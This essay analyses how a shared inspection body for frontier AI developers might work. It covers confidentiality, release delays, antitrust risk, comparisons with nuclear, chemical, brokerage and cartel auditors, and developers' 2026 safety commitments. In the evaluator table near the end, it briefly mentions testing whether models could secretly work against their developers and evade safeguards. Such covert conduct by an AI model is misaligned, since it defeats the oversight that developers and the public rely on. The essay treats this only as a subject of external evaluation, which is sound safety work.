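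A rival also has to trust the inspector to keep its secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The piece adds that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. OpenAI could reasonably ask about this tie before accepting METR as a shared inspector, though the tie isn't evidence that METR would leak anything.

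Too much secrecy is also a problem, because if the inspector can tell nobody about a failed safety check, a careful developer gets no assurance about its rivals. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that outside testing needs channels for reporting failed safety checks to the relevant outsiders, and that companies should have to fix the problems.

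Another protection is to let inspectors use a system without taking anything away. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating such an agreement in September 2026. Each would test the other's commercial models through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without seeing its weights, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. These tests would cover only models already on sale and would show little about how carefully they were developed. Inspectors could also test unreleased models on the developer's premises and take nothing away. However, if all the evidence stays with the developer, nobody else can recheck the findings later unless the agreement requires the developer to preserve that evidence.

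A pass-or-fail report reveals less than a full one, but if a model fails because it has a dangerous capability, rivals still learn that the capability is within reach. The short report also hides information that could expose a lenient auditor. In Gujarat, suspiciously many plants had readings just under the legal limit, a pattern that a list of passes would not have shown. The inspector could publish only the verdict and give the detailed results to a second auditor under the same duty of secrecy.

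Some technical methods let a company prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. The company can compute a short digital fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, of the model file that the inspectors tested. Any change to the file would almost certainly change the hash, so the inspectors can later check, without holding a copy, that the company released the same model. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a model got a certain score on an agreed test without revealing the model.

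But producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for very large models. The proof also can't show that the test was any good, or that the company didn't run a second test and hide the result. Every update to a model changes its fingerprint, so the body then has to decide whether to test the model again. These methods could replace some file copying, but inspectors would still have to talk to staff.

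### What delay does to a lead

Inspection also delays releases. Suppose every member has to wait four weeks for an inspection before it releases a model. Two developers that would have released their models in weeks 10 and 14 instead release them in weeks 14 and 18. Both lose four weeks of extra sales, but the first keeps its four-week lead, provided that the body has enough inspectors to avoid a queue.

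An outsider that doesn't wait gains on both of them. If the leading member starts *L* weeks ahead of the outsider, and it can't start on its next model until the current one has passed, its lead after *n* models is

*L* − *n* × *d*.

With a four-week inspection, the lead changes as follows:

| Lead at the start | After one model | After three models | After six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 | Outsider ahead by 8 weeks | Outsider ahead by 20 weeks |
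| 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 0 | Outsider ahead by 12 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 22 weeks | 14 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 48 weeks | 40 weeks | 28 weeks |

The delay from a single inspection would erase a one-month lead but have little effect on a one-year lead. However, a developer with a longer lead probably also has more valuable secrets, so it has more to lose from a leak.

The delays add up only if inspection stops development. If the developer can train its next model while inspectors test the current one, each release comes four weeks late, so a 26-week lead in released products falls to 22 weeks and stays there. The developer's lead in the laboratory doesn't shrink. Testing finished models therefore reduces a leader's advantage much less than an agreement to limit development itself, which is what Amodei has in mind when he writes about pacing.

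The outsider may also slow down when the leader does, because it learns from the leader's products and publications. If half of each delay passes on to the outsider, a 26-week lead shrinks to 14 weeks after six models, instead of to 2. *America First*, an online commentary, suggests that slower American development would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world, but labels this as speculation. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much American progress helps Chinese developers, which *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists among the questions on which the effect of regulation depends.

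Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without giving up America's lead. Anthropic has also warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe", according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The outcome depends on how far behind the developers outside the agreement are, and developers who want to avoid inspection have reason to exaggerate how close those competitors are.

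### Why joint safety standards can break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. If five developers agree that none of them will release a model until it has passed a common inspection, they are agreeing on when to bring their products to market, and a court could see that as a limit on output.

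A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, and the court rejected this defence. Felstead, who works on antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, therefore thinks a court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. He allows that judges might be more charitable to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. An AI safety standard would also address safety directly, whereas the engineers' ban restricted price competition.

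The legal risk grows as developers delegate more. Felstead compares the versions of the pausing scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* and sees little risk when each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the most risk in a formal agreement to pause. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but if one company's failed test obliges the others to stop, the contracts work much like a direct agreement among the developers.

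A developer that hires its own auditor runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. An auditor shared by several developers should be safer if it only inspects than if it can also suspend models. But the features that make an agreement effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. Antitrust officials also have reason to be suspicious of a shared auditor, because some price-fixing cartels have hired auditors to catch members who cheated.

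### The waiver request and what the law already permits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that a footnote mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Amodei also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

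Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded a few days later at Georgetown University. He said he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. Cohere, a smaller developer, made a similar complaint.

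Ferguson's objection is serious for any common body, because the largest developers could write standards that only they can afford to meet. But it doesn't rebut Amodei's argument that competition is part of the danger. A body that applied published standards, charged small members less and gave its founders no control over admission would give Ferguson less to object to than a private agreement on pace would.

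OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. He and Amodei may both be right, because Lehane was describing safety discussions, while Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains which kinds of cooperation antitrust law seems to allow. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they didn't share prices, output or business plans. Developers could probably share information about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences in the same way. Agreements about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are much riskier. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited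 developers with specific concerns to come and discuss them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

A common inspector would fall between these cases. If it collects confidential information from each developer and returns only a verdict, the developers learn less about one another's plans than they would by sharing reports directly. This secrecy protects them from both leaks and antitrust claims. The antitrust risk returns if a verdict obliges a company to delay its product.

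A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described there, the proposal would help developers warn one another but wouldn't cover a body that can fine them or hold back their models.

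Official guidance would be a more modest remedy. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that the law allows officials to weigh safety against lost competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and doesn't attribute their answers by name, so the responses aren't a representative survey of the profession.

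Before joining an inspection body, developers could submit its rules for such a letter, which would cost them little compared with a lawsuit. But the letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, so a company's lawyers might still advise against joining even if the federal government had no objection.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop work when their models reach specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to do this soon. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators' duty of secrecy would have a clear exception, since they would have 72 hours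 to report certain imminent dangers to the department. Compulsory inspection is therefore legally safer for a developer than a voluntary agreement with its rivals. This may give a company good reason to wait for Congress even if it sincerely wants a common inspector, though companies that don't want one can use the same argument.

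## Common inspection bodies in other industries

Companies in several other industries have accepted a common inspector, sometimes without being legally required to. Congress requires American brokers to join one, but nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers set up their own inspection bodies, and some price-fixing cartels secretly hired an inspector. These bodies differed in what could happen to a member that failed an inspection, so comparing their records helps separate what gets companies to join from what makes them more careful.

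### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough. It told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities, which knew little about how well others ran their plants, founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

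The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluated each nuclear plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. INPO's standards were broader and more demanding than those of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but INPO had no legal authority. It set objectives, let each utility decide how to meet them and relied on peer pressure.

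The utilities' insurance arrangements added to that pressure. INPO gave its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers property damage and the cost of buying replacement power. The blogger Jack Devanney, who thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the government's, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also thinks the utilities founded INPO because they realised that federal liability law could make them all pay for an accident at one plant, which gave each a reason to want the others inspected.

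The NRC could also act where INPO couldn't. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which compares the chemical industry with nuclear power, reports that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. In one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

INPO kept its reports from the public. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read them, but could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO officials told GAO that publication would make staff less candid and push utilities to defend themselves by meeting the legal minimum instead of aiming higher. The argument is plausible because INPO depended on people volunteering information about problems, though its officials had an interest in making it.

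However, INPO's secrecy kept some safety information from the public. About 12 times in two years, the NRC dropped a planned public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of these notices was about a type of relief valve that had been set wrongly at three plants. The utilities knew about the problem, but the public lost a chance to learn that the NRC considered it relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

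A good private inspector can lead the government to inspect less. In 1981, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent teams to examine the management of ten nuclear plants. Its staff found that evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspector, were similar but more comprehensive, so from 1982 the NRC cut its own to between three and six a year.

The NRC later dropped these inspections because of a failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 1979, it had found a weakness in the plant's water supply system and recommended an extra pump, but gave the utility time to consider alternatives. An NRC team examined the plant's management in the summer of 1984. The utility still hadn't installed the pump when a series of equipment faults and operator errors knocked out the system. The NRC then began inspecting the hardware of selected safety systems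 in depth, and looked at management when it found something wrong.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement is hard to test. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

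### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry also had a reputation to repair. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash surveyed environmental codes written by American trade associations and found that they appeared only in industries that the public distrusted or considered unsafe.

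The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained over 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company had to commit to reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. It assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the code, but it never did.

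King and Lenox tested whether this worked. Since 1987, federal law had required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare members with other companies before and after the programme began. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, calculated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more.

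Only about 130 of the companies belonged in 1990, though they owned roughly a third of the plants. Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than similar companies and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox offer two explanations. A company as big as DuPont gains so much from the industry's reputation that it may benefit from improving it even if others contribute nothing, while a heavy polluter may want the protection that membership provides. The second explanation is hard to confirm, because many of these companies probably belonged to the trade association before the code existed. King and Lenox found no sign that polluters rushed to join later.

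From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind each year by 0.045 standard deviations of emissions among similar plants. Non-members' total emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members' fell less than 2 points faster. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that published only its members' progress could have claimed a great success.

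The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve them. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little data, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them fewer easy improvements. The programme may have helped non-members most, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

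The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined, the study used the pressure that pollution regulators put on each company to predict which would join. This method works only if the pressure affects accidents solely by making companies join, but it might well have made them more careful anyway. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

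If the smaller figure is right, a code without real sanctions still prevented some accidents but had no visible effect on pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members may have followed the code's advice only where safety was already profitable. That would be discouraging for AI, where inspectors are needed mainly for unprofitable precautions.

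Responsible Care may also have protected its members from the effects of one another's mistakes. Barnett and King found signs that the programme reduced the harm that spread from its participants to the rest of the industry. Companies could therefore value membership whether or not it made anybody safer.

### What certification changed

In 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that its members would need certification from outside auditors. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, accredited firms audited both headquarters and plants. They checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but didn't check its pollution against any fixed level.

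The published study *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in program members' emissions when certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same period, and finds no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applies the same method to 1,136 plants and finds no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

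These results give reason to doubt that outside auditors can rescue a weak code. They don't show that auditing is useless, partly because certification came late. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the original programme's activities, up from 13% in 1988, so auditors may have had little left to add. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues also cites two careful studies of a similar certificate, ISO 14001, which found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. But confirming that a company has a system for managing risk doesn't establish that the risk is low. The Gujarat auditors measured chimney emissions directly, and plants polluted less once auditors reported those measurements honestly.

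The American Chemistry Council still presents its members' progress without comparing it with that of non-members. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists nearly 1,200 audited facilities and reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017.

### Brokers and the model of a lax self-regulator

A broker can cheat its customers in ways that neither they nor its competitors notice. Since 1934, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, has relied partly on industry-run bodies to police such cheating. One of these, FINRA, has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that FINRA bars can't carry on as a non-member.

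*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why such a body, if it aims to make its members as well off as possible, would enforce its rules too weakly without government oversight. *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) works through the same model with numbers, which makes it easier to follow.

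A client gives a broker money to invest. The investment has a 25% chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns 20. Only the broker sees the result, so after a success it can report 20 and keep the other 180. The client can prevent this by promising the broker a large enough fee for reporting a success. The self-regulator can also investigate reports of failure, and a broker that it catches lying loses the 180. If the chance of investigation is *p*, lying pays 180 with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. Brokers in this version dislike risk, and value money by its square root. The smallest fee that keeps them honest is therefore

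(1 − *p*)² × 180.

More investigation lowers fees, which helps clients and hurts brokers. But if fees are too high, few clients hire a broker. Clients' other uses for their money are worth between 5 and 105, depending on the client. The table shows the results when an investigation costs the self-regulator 10 and clients pay for it.

| Chance of investigation | Fee that keeps a broker honest | Clients who hire a broker | Brokers' payoff | Clients' payoff |
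|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The self-regulator sets enforcement at 32%, well below the level customers would choose. It keeps some enforcement because customers would otherwise stay away. No broker in the model commits fraud, because the fees keep brokers honest. But the lax enforcement means customers pay higher prices, and brokers who otherwise compete with one another share monopoly profits.

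Now suppose that the government can add its own investigations after seeing what the self-regulator has done. Each costs 40, because the government knows less about the business. If the self-regulator stays at 32%, the government adds another 32%, and the brokers' payoff drops from 17 to 10. If the self-regulator moves up to 67%, the government adds none and the brokers get 11, so the self-regulator moves up. The government improves enforcement without investigating anyone, and DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that the self-regulator does just enough to keep the government from investigating.

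The threat of government investigation doesn't always make the self-regulator do the whole job. If investments succeed half the time, brokers get a payoff of 15 when the self-regulator investigates enough to keep the government out, and 31 when it stays lax and the government investigates too. The self-regulator therefore leaves part of the job to the government, though its exact choice may depend on the model allowing only three levels of enforcement. Customers are still much better off than without the government, with a payoff of 40 instead of 23.

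In a laboratory experiment by Van Koten and Ortmann, people who played the self-regulator and the government behaved as the model predicts. Participants saw the payoffs in a table, and the researchers assumed that brokers and clients would act as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that people can find the strategy when the payoffs are clear, but it does not show that FINRA uses it.

Some of FINRA's history fits the concern that an industry can capture its own inspector. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police the dealers, but they had a strong voice in it. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public, and now requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the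 industry. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA opened an office for whistleblowers. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, thinks it could learn from these reforms. He also notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared the arrangement with alternatives and judged its expertise, flexibility and lower cost to be worth the risk of capture. But the SEC isn't a neutral judge, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if FINRA didn't exist. As with INPO, there are no comparable non-members to show how brokers would behave without inspection.

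Brokers in the model do not face the safety dilemma described earlier, because a broker's fraud hurts its client but not other brokers. AI developers do benefit from one another's care, at least in the five-developer example, so their body would have one more reason than the brokers' body to enforce its rules. It would still tend to stop requiring more care once further care benefited only the public. The model therefore supports government pressure even on a body that developers sincerely want.

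DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, add that a self-regulator can leave customers worse off than no self-regulator would, because its investigations can replace the stronger penalty of a ruined reputation. In a study of who should oversee self-regulators, van Koten notes that self-regulators may also hide violations they have found. If a developers' body kept its findings secret, customers might stop asking hard questions about a certified company and might not learn what the body knew.

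### A cartel's accountant

Members of a price-fixing cartel promise to limit their sales so that prices stay high, but each can gain by secretly selling more, and no government will enforce their agreement. From 1971 to 1999, the leading European producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics, ran such a cartel. In its last years they relied on AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy. According to the European Commission's 2003 decision, AC-Treuhand collected the members' sales figures, calculated how far each had strayed from its agreed market share, kept the cartel's documents in its own offices, and helped settle disputes.

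The companies submitted to this because they kept the cartel's profits, even though they had no legal duty to submit and a strong legal reason not to. AC-Treuhand couldn't fine anyone, but it didn't need to, because every member knew that a rival who learned of its cheating could cut prices to take customers back. In the terms used for AI developers, AC-Treuhand was an inspection body without the power to punish, and its reports let the members punish each other. Citizens in the Bonn experiment preferred the same combination when their information was perfect.

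The cartel lasted 28 years, which suggests that common verification can keep rivals cooperating for a long time. However, other firms did the checking for most of that period, and cartels that collapse early are seldom discovered. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 in 2003, then €348,000 in 2009 for its part in two further cartels. The EU's highest court upheld the 2009 fines in 2015.

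Verification was easier for a cartel than it would be for AI developers, because sales are countable and an accountant can check them against invoices. Cartel members can also retaliate quickly and fairly cheaply, whereas in a short AI race retaliation may come after the careless developer has already won. A developer that retaliates by cutting its own safety work also puts the public at greater risk, while customers gain when a cartel member retaliates by cutting its price.

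### Why companies joined and why they took more care

| Body | Why companies took part | What a careless or cheating member risked | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Shared blame for accidents, insurance | Peer pressure, trouble with insurers, action by the NRC | One scholar's favourable verdict, no non-members to compare |
| Responsible Care | The industry's reputation, other benefits of the trade association | Expulsion, which never happened | No improvement in pollution, possibly fewer accidents |
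| FINRA | The law | Fines, suspension, a permanent ban | Reforms after scandals, no comparable non-members |
| AC-Treuhand | Cartel profits | Retaliation by other members | A long-lived cartel |

Companies joined these bodies for reasons that had little to do with how well the bodies enforced their rules. Responsible Care attracted many of the largest chemical companies while requiring little that anyone could check. If many developers joined an AI inspection body, that would therefore be poor evidence that it worked, and might even suggest that they didn't expect strict enforcement.

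A shared reputation gives companies a motive to found a common body, but the body's purpose is then to protect that reputation. King and Lenox point out that a fishing village suffers directly if its members catch too many fish, while a chemical company suffers from a competitor's pollution mainly if the public hears about it. The chemical industry's trade association can therefore solve its members' problem by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. AI developers have both motives, because a bad enough accident at one company would harm the others directly as well as damage their reputations.

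INPO and FINRA had stronger backing than their members' good opinion. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. This is a hypothesis based mainly on one comparison, between the nuclear power and chemical industries. Other differences between the two industries could explain the outcome. There were fewer nuclear utilities than chemical companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent an extra month on safety didn't lose its customers to a faster rival. INPO may therefore have had an easier problem, which would make its success weaker evidence that the same methods would restrain companies in a race.

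The later history of Responsible Care helps narrow the hypothesis. Certification brought in informed outsiders but led to no measurable change. The outsiders had no pollution standard to apply, and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the code. Outsiders probably need both a standard strict enough to constrain firms and someone willing to act when a firm fails it. INPO had the NRC to act on failures, and the cartel members did so themselves.

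Holding out was also less of a problem in these industries than in the five-developer example. Brokers couldn't legally hold out, and a nuclear utility that did might have lost its insurance. In the cartel, a producer that stayed outside could have profited from the high prices, but a handful of companies made most of the product and had all agreed to take part. Most chemical companies stayed outside Responsible Care, and Nash notes that outsiders often share in what a trade association achieves, for example through lobbying. The programme survived because its members didn't need every company to join. It also required so little of them that they lost hardly anything to the companies that stayed out.

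### What is different about AI

The small number of leading AI developers should make inspection easier. Thomas expects that an AI counterpart to FINRA would have about a dozen members, few enough for the public and a supervising agency to watch each one closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But the small number would also make members harder to punish. FINRA can ban one firm without much effect on the market, while suspending one of the largest AI developers would cut off a large share of the world's users and perhaps some government departments. The body would also lose a significant part of its funding, since only about a dozen companies would pay for it.

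The pace of change in AI is harder to deal with. INPO's 17-month inspection interval suits a plant that runs for decades with much the same equipment. An AI company can release several models in that time, and Responsible Care's three-year certificate would last longer than most of them. FINRA's procedure for changing its rules is more promising. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, while larger ones take a few months. This keeps FINRA's rules up to date, but AI inspectors would still need to learn how each new model works, and they would have less experience than the former plant operators whom Devanney praises.

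National borders have also helped American inspection bodies. A nuclear plant in Ohio doesn't lose business to a careless plant in China, and a foreign broker has to follow American rules to trade in American markets. A country could likewise make inspection a condition of selling AI models to its residents. But it couldn't stop a foreign developer from selling elsewhere or releasing its model as a free download, and it couldn't protect its residents from an accident abroad. The chemical industry is the closest parallel, since the accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, harmed the reputation of American companies.

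The lack of a settled measure of AI safety may matter most. AC-Treuhand had sales figures, and King and Lenox had a federal database of toxic emissions. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without that database, Responsible Care would have looked successful, because the industry's emissions were falling and its members said they were following the code. An AI inspection body could count completed tests and repaired faults from its first day, but it would have no measure like pounds of arsenic released for comparing its members with the developers that stayed outside.

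## What AI developers have agreed to and what they have refused

Without a measure of AI safety, what developers have already accepted is the best evidence of how much inspection they would accept. By early December 2026, the leading American developers were publishing safety reports and had promised to hire outside auditors, and three of them were planning a common standards body. No developer had publicly given an outsider the power to fine it or stop a release.

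### Promises and self-reports

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test new systems before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose worst risks they couldn't control. Neither set of promises came with a penalty for breaking them. Most of the largest American developers published a framework, but Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 several weeks before the safety report on it, and Anthropic later dropped its own guarantee.

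On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles, an initiative of King Charles III. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the signatories accept that developers and deployers should share responsibility proportionately for foreseeable harms, but the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. As reported, the principles don't assign anyone to inspect developers.

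The "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada joined in November, commits its signatories to a little more. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. If each company decides which tests to permit, its rivals gain little assurance from the pledge.

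### Auditors that developers choose themselves

Developers have gone furthest in hiring their own auditors. After Amodei promised evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control:

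1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't require them to publish the audits. The board committee comes closest to having the power to stop a release, but its members are directors of the company that wants to release the model, and the accord doesn't specify what they must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

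The companies later accepted some deadlines. The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and it met the companies on 3 December. CNA reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can't check much else without published reports.

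In November 2026, OpenAI made more specific agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Reported access or focus |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, some of them unreleased, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
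| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss and how to improve them | The tests that OpenAI runs on a model after its main training |
| Goodfire | How models change during training, to help with debugging and alignment | Work inside OpenAI on models still in training |

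Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI may also let assessors see source code, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible. That is far more than SecureBio could learn about Astra in four days. But OpenAI tailors access to each project, while Amodei promised standing access. OpenAI also describes longer "embedded engagements" as still to come, so it had only partly matched Anthropic's pledge.

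Goodfire will publish its findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI has promised further reports from its assessment programme and says that public reporting helps people see more clearly how companies manage risk. ITPro does not mention any rule on whether OpenAI can edit or delay these reports. None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a release, so a bad finding would affect a launch only if OpenAI acted on it, either by choice or under pressure from publication.

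METR's several roles show how few evaluators do this work. Amodei named it as an example of an embedded evaluator, it has a contract with OpenAI, and its founder was a candidate for a post at the planned standards body. METR is still not a common inspector, because each developer can end its own arrangement. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the companies keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). METR's agreement with OpenAI came a month later.

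Developers have also accepted something closer to a shared inspector, though they rarely describe it that way. They can voluntarily submit their latest models to the American government for review up to 30 days before release, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The same reviewer sees models from several competitors, as an inspection body would. But the government hasn't published which models qualify or how the review works, so a developer can't tell whether its rival went through the same review.

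### The plan for a common standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA that would test the most advanced models before release. He wanted the government to oversee it, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers to staff it, and industry to pay for most of it. He argued that it would need substantial funding to attract good people and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Hassabis left that role in August and now chairs Google DeepMind.

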